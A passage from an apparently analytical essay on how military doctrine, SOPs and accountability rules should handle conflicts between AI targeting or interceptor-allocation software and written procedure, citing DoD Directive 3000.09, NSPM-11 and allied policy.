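Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the directive for leaving out decision-support systems. They are probably right about a separate platform such as Maven, because the directive covers only weapon systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for prioritising targets that an operator has selected. The directive therefore seems to cover recommendations on a Patriot or Aegis screen, but might not cover the same recommendations from separate software.

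*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes closing the gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still leave out software whose recommendations go to a person for approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a more direct proposal, to add human oversight of decision-support systems to the directive by name.

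A newer edition of the directive may have replaced the one quoted here. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal described the update as already made in June, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still called it pending in late July. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, and the guidance issued under it.

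The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put some of these requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill was still a committee draft in July.

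The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) came out on 8 April, after the 2023 directive and in the same month as the first DASH experiment. ExecutiveGov reports that the note warns of AI's poor grasp of context and calls for human judgement in some processes, especially high-risk ones. An air battle manager who reads this will know that a person has to decide, but may still not know how much weight to give the TTPs relative to the software's ranked list.

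Allied texts use similarly broad language. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, quotes British policy from November 2024 as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Australia's own policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls. The article argues that published Australian doctrine has not yet turned these requirements into a standard for a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike.

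The writer illustrates the gap with a scene. At 2:47 in the morning, an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. No standard operating procedure covers the situation, so the commander makes one up, starting by asking the legal officer whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

### Five ways to write the rule

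The two-missile SOP from the weapon-assignment example tells a unit to fire two interceptors at the most dangerous threat, while the software recommends spreading them across the threats. Each of the following invented clauses would settle that conflict differently.

| Design | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Guidance prevails unless a named commander departs from it | "Fire two interceptors at the most dangerous threat. Only the battery commander, or an officer named in the day's orders, may approve another allocation." |
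| The machine prevails inside an envelope, a set of conditions approved beforehand | "When the airspace controller has closed the sector to friendly aircraft and ten or more hostile tracks are inbound, use the software's allocation. This authority ends after 20 minutes unless the battery commander renews it." |
| Engineers build the guidance into the software | "The software assigns two interceptors to every ballistic missile and keeps four in reserve. It shows the crew no plan that breaks either limit." |
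| Crews may depart, but the unit logs and reviews it | "The crew may use either allocation. The system records the recommendation, the crew's choice and the reason, and the battalion reviews the entry within three days." |
| Approval lapses with each software version | "The crew may use allocations from version 7.1. After an update, it fires two interceptors at the most dangerous threat until it has passed the test for the new version." |

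Leaving departures from procedure to a named commander keeps the usual arrangement and stops a bad input from changing the plan by itself, but decisions can queue up. Suppose the software and the SOP disagree in 26 of every 100 engagements, and the commander needs two minutes for each disagreement. At 20 engagements an hour, the disagreements take about ten minutes to resolve. At 150 an hour, they take 78 minutes, so the commander can't keep up. When the Air Force made Patriot batteries ask permission before every shot in 2003, the same problem threatened the troops they were protecting.

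An envelope lets the commander approve certain departures before the raid. This is better than delegating to more officers, because naming everyone on the shift would amount to a general permission. CSET similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision-support system.

The best argument for an envelope is that officers have time to examine its conditions, as regulators did for airline pilots, while the crew has only seconds to act. The directive already treats some defensive weapons this way. It exempts them from a special senior review if an operator can stop them and they defend a base or ship against equipment, such as missiles, in "time-critical or saturation attacks".

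But the software may itself determine whether the conditions apply. Patriot classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so an envelope for those missiles would have included the aircraft. The sample clause reduces this risk by relying partly on an airspace controller. The battery's radar still supplies the count of ten tracks, so a burst of ghost tracks could meet that condition, but the closed sector should keep friendly aircraft away.

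The time limit on an approval also matters. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting for them one by one, or how far the commander who gave it would be responsible for an unlawful attack. In 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Requiring a new approval would at least make someone check what else is in that area.

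American units also can't write envelopes for some weapons on their own authority. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, outside a few exempt uses such as local defence. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones could carry out a whole attack by themselves, but that their design and operating procedure left the final decision to an operator. A clause obliging that operator to accept every recommendation would take that decision away.

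Building guidance into the software spares the crew from resolving the conflict themselves. The software can also handle thousands of options an hour, and engineers can test the limits before a battle. But the Aegis identification rules showed that software can apply a written instruction perfectly and still mislabel an airliner. In coalitions, according to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. The ally's software might recommend an attack that Australian ROE forbid, or hide one that they allow.

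Each country's officers could enter and test its limits in a separate file. The screen could show how many options each country's file has removed, so a commander knows when to ask about them. NSPM-11 offers some protection against hidden changes by requiring assurance that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. But officials in Washington may know of a change long before the crew does.

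If crews may choose either allocation, the unit can learn which works better. An article in The Cove proposes a review record for each AI-recommended strike that names the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. CSET proposes that a "responsible AI officer" in each unit record software flaws and user mistakes, as the services already record accidents. These officers would also spread knowledge of AI within the unit and report incidents to a higher authority.

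Logged departures are reviewed only after the shot, so this design is unsuitable for ROE. A log of departures would also miss cases in which the software and the SOP agreed and were both wrong, as they were with the Tornado. The system should therefore record every recommendation automatically, which would also remove a reason to follow the SOP just to avoid paperwork. In the earlier example with independent errors, a random sample of 100 agreements would have a better than 90 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision, although reviewers would still have to recognise it.

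Software updates can change what a familiar label or ranking means, and tying approval to a software version addresses this. The directive requires testing after changes to a weapon, and a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms become substantially different from what officials approved. These requirements cover the weapon but not the crew's understanding of the new version. CSET proposes that units go through a continuous cycle of certification and share their performance figures with data scientists and other analysts. Operators in lethal operations would take exams for a qualification suited to their role.

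Frequent updates could make recertification unworkable. If recertification takes five days, a unit that gets an update every 30 days spends a sixth of its time without approval, and one that gets weekly updates spends five days in every seven without it. A commander might then delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault. Testing capacity may also be short, since the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

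A sensible approach is to match the test to the change. Engineers could run the old and new versions of the software on 1,000 recorded raids overnight and retrain the crew only where the recommendations differ. They would have to examine the differences by type of target, because a change in only ten recommendations out of 1,000 would matter if those ten were half of the airliners in the recordings.

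Units at war would also need an exception. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive its senior review for urgent military need, and *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, sets notification requirements for waivers. An SOP could similarly let a brigade commander extend approval for a week, provided that the testers are notified immediately.

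A battery could combine several of these clauses, for instance an envelope for large raids, a named commander for everything else, and a log throughout. The riskiest choice would be an envelope without recertification, because the crew would have to follow recommendations from a version of the system it had never practised with.

### One conflict through a revision cycle

Suppose a battalion has 24 interceptors and an SOP that assigns two to each target, starting with the most dangerous. It might handle a repeated conflict with the software like this:

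1. *Log.* Over three months, crews record 30 cases in which the software recommended one interceptor per small drone and the SOP required two. The responsible AI officer notices that 27 of these came in raids of more than 12 drones, when the battalion could not fire two at each.
2. *Diagnosis.* The officer checks the obvious causes. The conflicts occurred under two software versions, so an update did not cause them, and recordings confirm that the drones were real.
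3. *Simulation.* Analysts model a raid of 20 equally dangerous drones, giving each interceptor a 0.7 chance of a kill. Under the SOP, eight drones go untouched and about one of the other twelve survives, so 9.1 get through on average. The software fires one interceptor at each drone and uses the remaining four as second shots. On average, 5.2 get through.
4. *Exercise.* Crews try both plans against target drones, with their own radar and under time pressure.
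5. *Decision.* The battalion commander and the software's engineers compare the results and decide what to change.

The exercise matters because the simulation assumes that the radar can guide interceptors to 20 places as well as it can to 12. The decision could go any of these ways:

| Finding | Drones that get through under the software's plan | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors hit 70 per cent of the time, as assumed | 5.2 | The SOP. Crews fire two per target only when they have enough for every target |
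| With 20 targets, the hit rate falls to 50 per cent | 9.0 | The model. Its kill probability has to fall as the number of targets rises |
| A gun unit will take over small drones next month | 5.2 | Neither. The officer records the reason and sets a date to look again |

At a hit rate of 50 per cent, the software's plan is practically no better than the SOP, although the simulation had shown a large advantage. A single raid might not reveal this, because with 24 shots crews would expect about 17 hits at the higher rate and 12 at the lower one, and luck could hide that difference. Two or three raids would make it much clearer.

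The battalion also has to say what each side is trying to achieve. If one drone were heading for a fuel depot, the commander might keep two interceptors for it even if more drones got through elsewhere. The simulation treated all 20 drones as equally dangerous, so it can't show whether that choice would be right.

After either the SOP or the model is changed, the crew practises again, and the officer reviews the next three months of records to see whether the conflict returns.

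### Software that changes faster than manuals

The battalion commander could sign the new SOP in an afternoon, but if the two-missile rule came from a joint publication, a full revision would nominally take 300 days. Software updated monthly would go through about ten versions in that time.

The 2023 directive has the same mismatch. Before the services field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, but the directive requires only a periodic review of TTPs and doctrine. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September, eight days after the Pentagon's chief information officer signed it.

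US Army doctrine writers have also begun using language models to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, improve grammar and suggest ideas, according to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*. One writer, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, gave a tool some early thoughts, got back three paragraphs and kept one sentence. Another tool drew on an outdated manual while writers were preparing a test on doctrine. They caught the error only because the person creating the test was an expert on the subject.

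Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, said that people will check every line a model produces. This is sensible, especially because AI planners may later draw on the finished manuals. If an obsolete rule ended up in a new manual, an AI planner could repeat it with a citation that looked current. The checking also limits how much time AI can save. Drafting takes only 90 of the 300 days for a joint publication, so halving the drafting time would still leave 255 days.

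It is better to keep fast-changing details out of doctrine. Version numbers, hit rates and the meaning of a confidence score belong in an SOP that a commander can replace quickly. Doctrine could contain rules that remain useful however often the software is updated, such as "Before an operation, commanders decide who settles a disagreement between the software and the procedure, and what the crew does if that person cannot answer in time."

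Training has to keep up as well. CSIS recommends using new command software in exercises from the start, so that doctrine and tactics develop alongside it. An officer quoted by The Cove thought the training cycle was even slower than the doctrine cycle. If so, crews could receive a revised SOP long before they practise it, and they might go back to the old one under stress.

### Who answers for a departure

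Under the 2023 directive, everyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and ROE. A crew cannot meet that duty just by citing a recommendation, and citing the SOP is not always enough either, for instance if the crew could see that following it meant firing at a friendly aircraft.

NSPM-11 adds little on this point. Its passage holding commanders accountable at every level concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not the choice of targets.

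An article in The Cove looks instead to command responsibility under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. The treaty requires commanders to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates, and they can be responsible if they had enough information to foresee a breach and did nothing feasible to stop it. This rule is a poor fit for a crew's honest mistake in trusting a wrong label, but a better one when a commander has read months of logs showing that officers approve strikes without checking them and has let the practice continue. Good records therefore expose commanders to more blame, which may be one reason to have someone outside the unit keep a copy.

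For honest mistakes, a fair division of responsibility would follow what each person could control:

| What the operator did | What the operator answers for | What others answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation against the SOP | Whether the rules allowed it, and what evidence supported it | Approving that software version for the task |
| Rejected a recommendation and followed the SOP | Ignoring clear evidence that the SOP did not fit | Keeping an outdated SOP in force |
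| Followed both when both were wrong | Skipping a check that there was time to make | Faulty shared data, or training that discouraged checks |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one designated person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Investigators would then know whom to question, but that person could become a scapegoat for decisions made elsewhere. In the scene at 2:47, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. An article in The Cove suggests five scripted questions for such moments, including where the data came from and whether Australian ROE allow the strike, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. If the software does not already display where the data came from, whoever set the time limit deserves some of the blame for a bad answer.

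The same writer proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and a flag for the data source, and that the commander acknowledge each. None of these items indicates whether the recommendation departs from the SOP. Reading that out as a fifth item would take a few seconds, and the commander could not later claim to have missed the conflict.

Protecting people from punishment is harder. If a force protects only those who follow written procedure, a cautious operator will reject every recommendation that contradicts it. The argument against such a policy is that the machine becomes useful only when it agrees with the procedure. In the earlier invented figures, that operator would make ten fewer correct decisions in every 100 than the machine.

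A machine recommendation that matches the procedure may save time, but it doesn't change the choice. Recommendations can still be useful where the procedure leaves a choice open, such as the route of an attack. Rules of engagement also usually permit a shot without requiring it, so an operator can often accept a recommendation to hold fire without breaking any rule.

Disagreement is also a useful warning, because the procedure is wrong far more often when the machine contradicts it. With the same figures, if the crew makes a further check in the 26 cases of disagreement and that check is right 90 per cent of the time, the crew gets about 95 of the 100 cases right. That is better than always following either the machine or the procedure. If the check is right less than about 69 per cent of the time, the crew would make fewer mistakes by always following the machine.

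A force can get this benefit and still protect people who follow procedure if the procedure covers conflicts with the software's recommendations. The two-missile SOP could read: "If the software recommends another allocation, check the track's speed, height and identification, then use the allocation the evidence supports. If there is no time to check, fire two at the most dangerous threat." An operator who made the check would have followed the SOP whichever allocation they chose.
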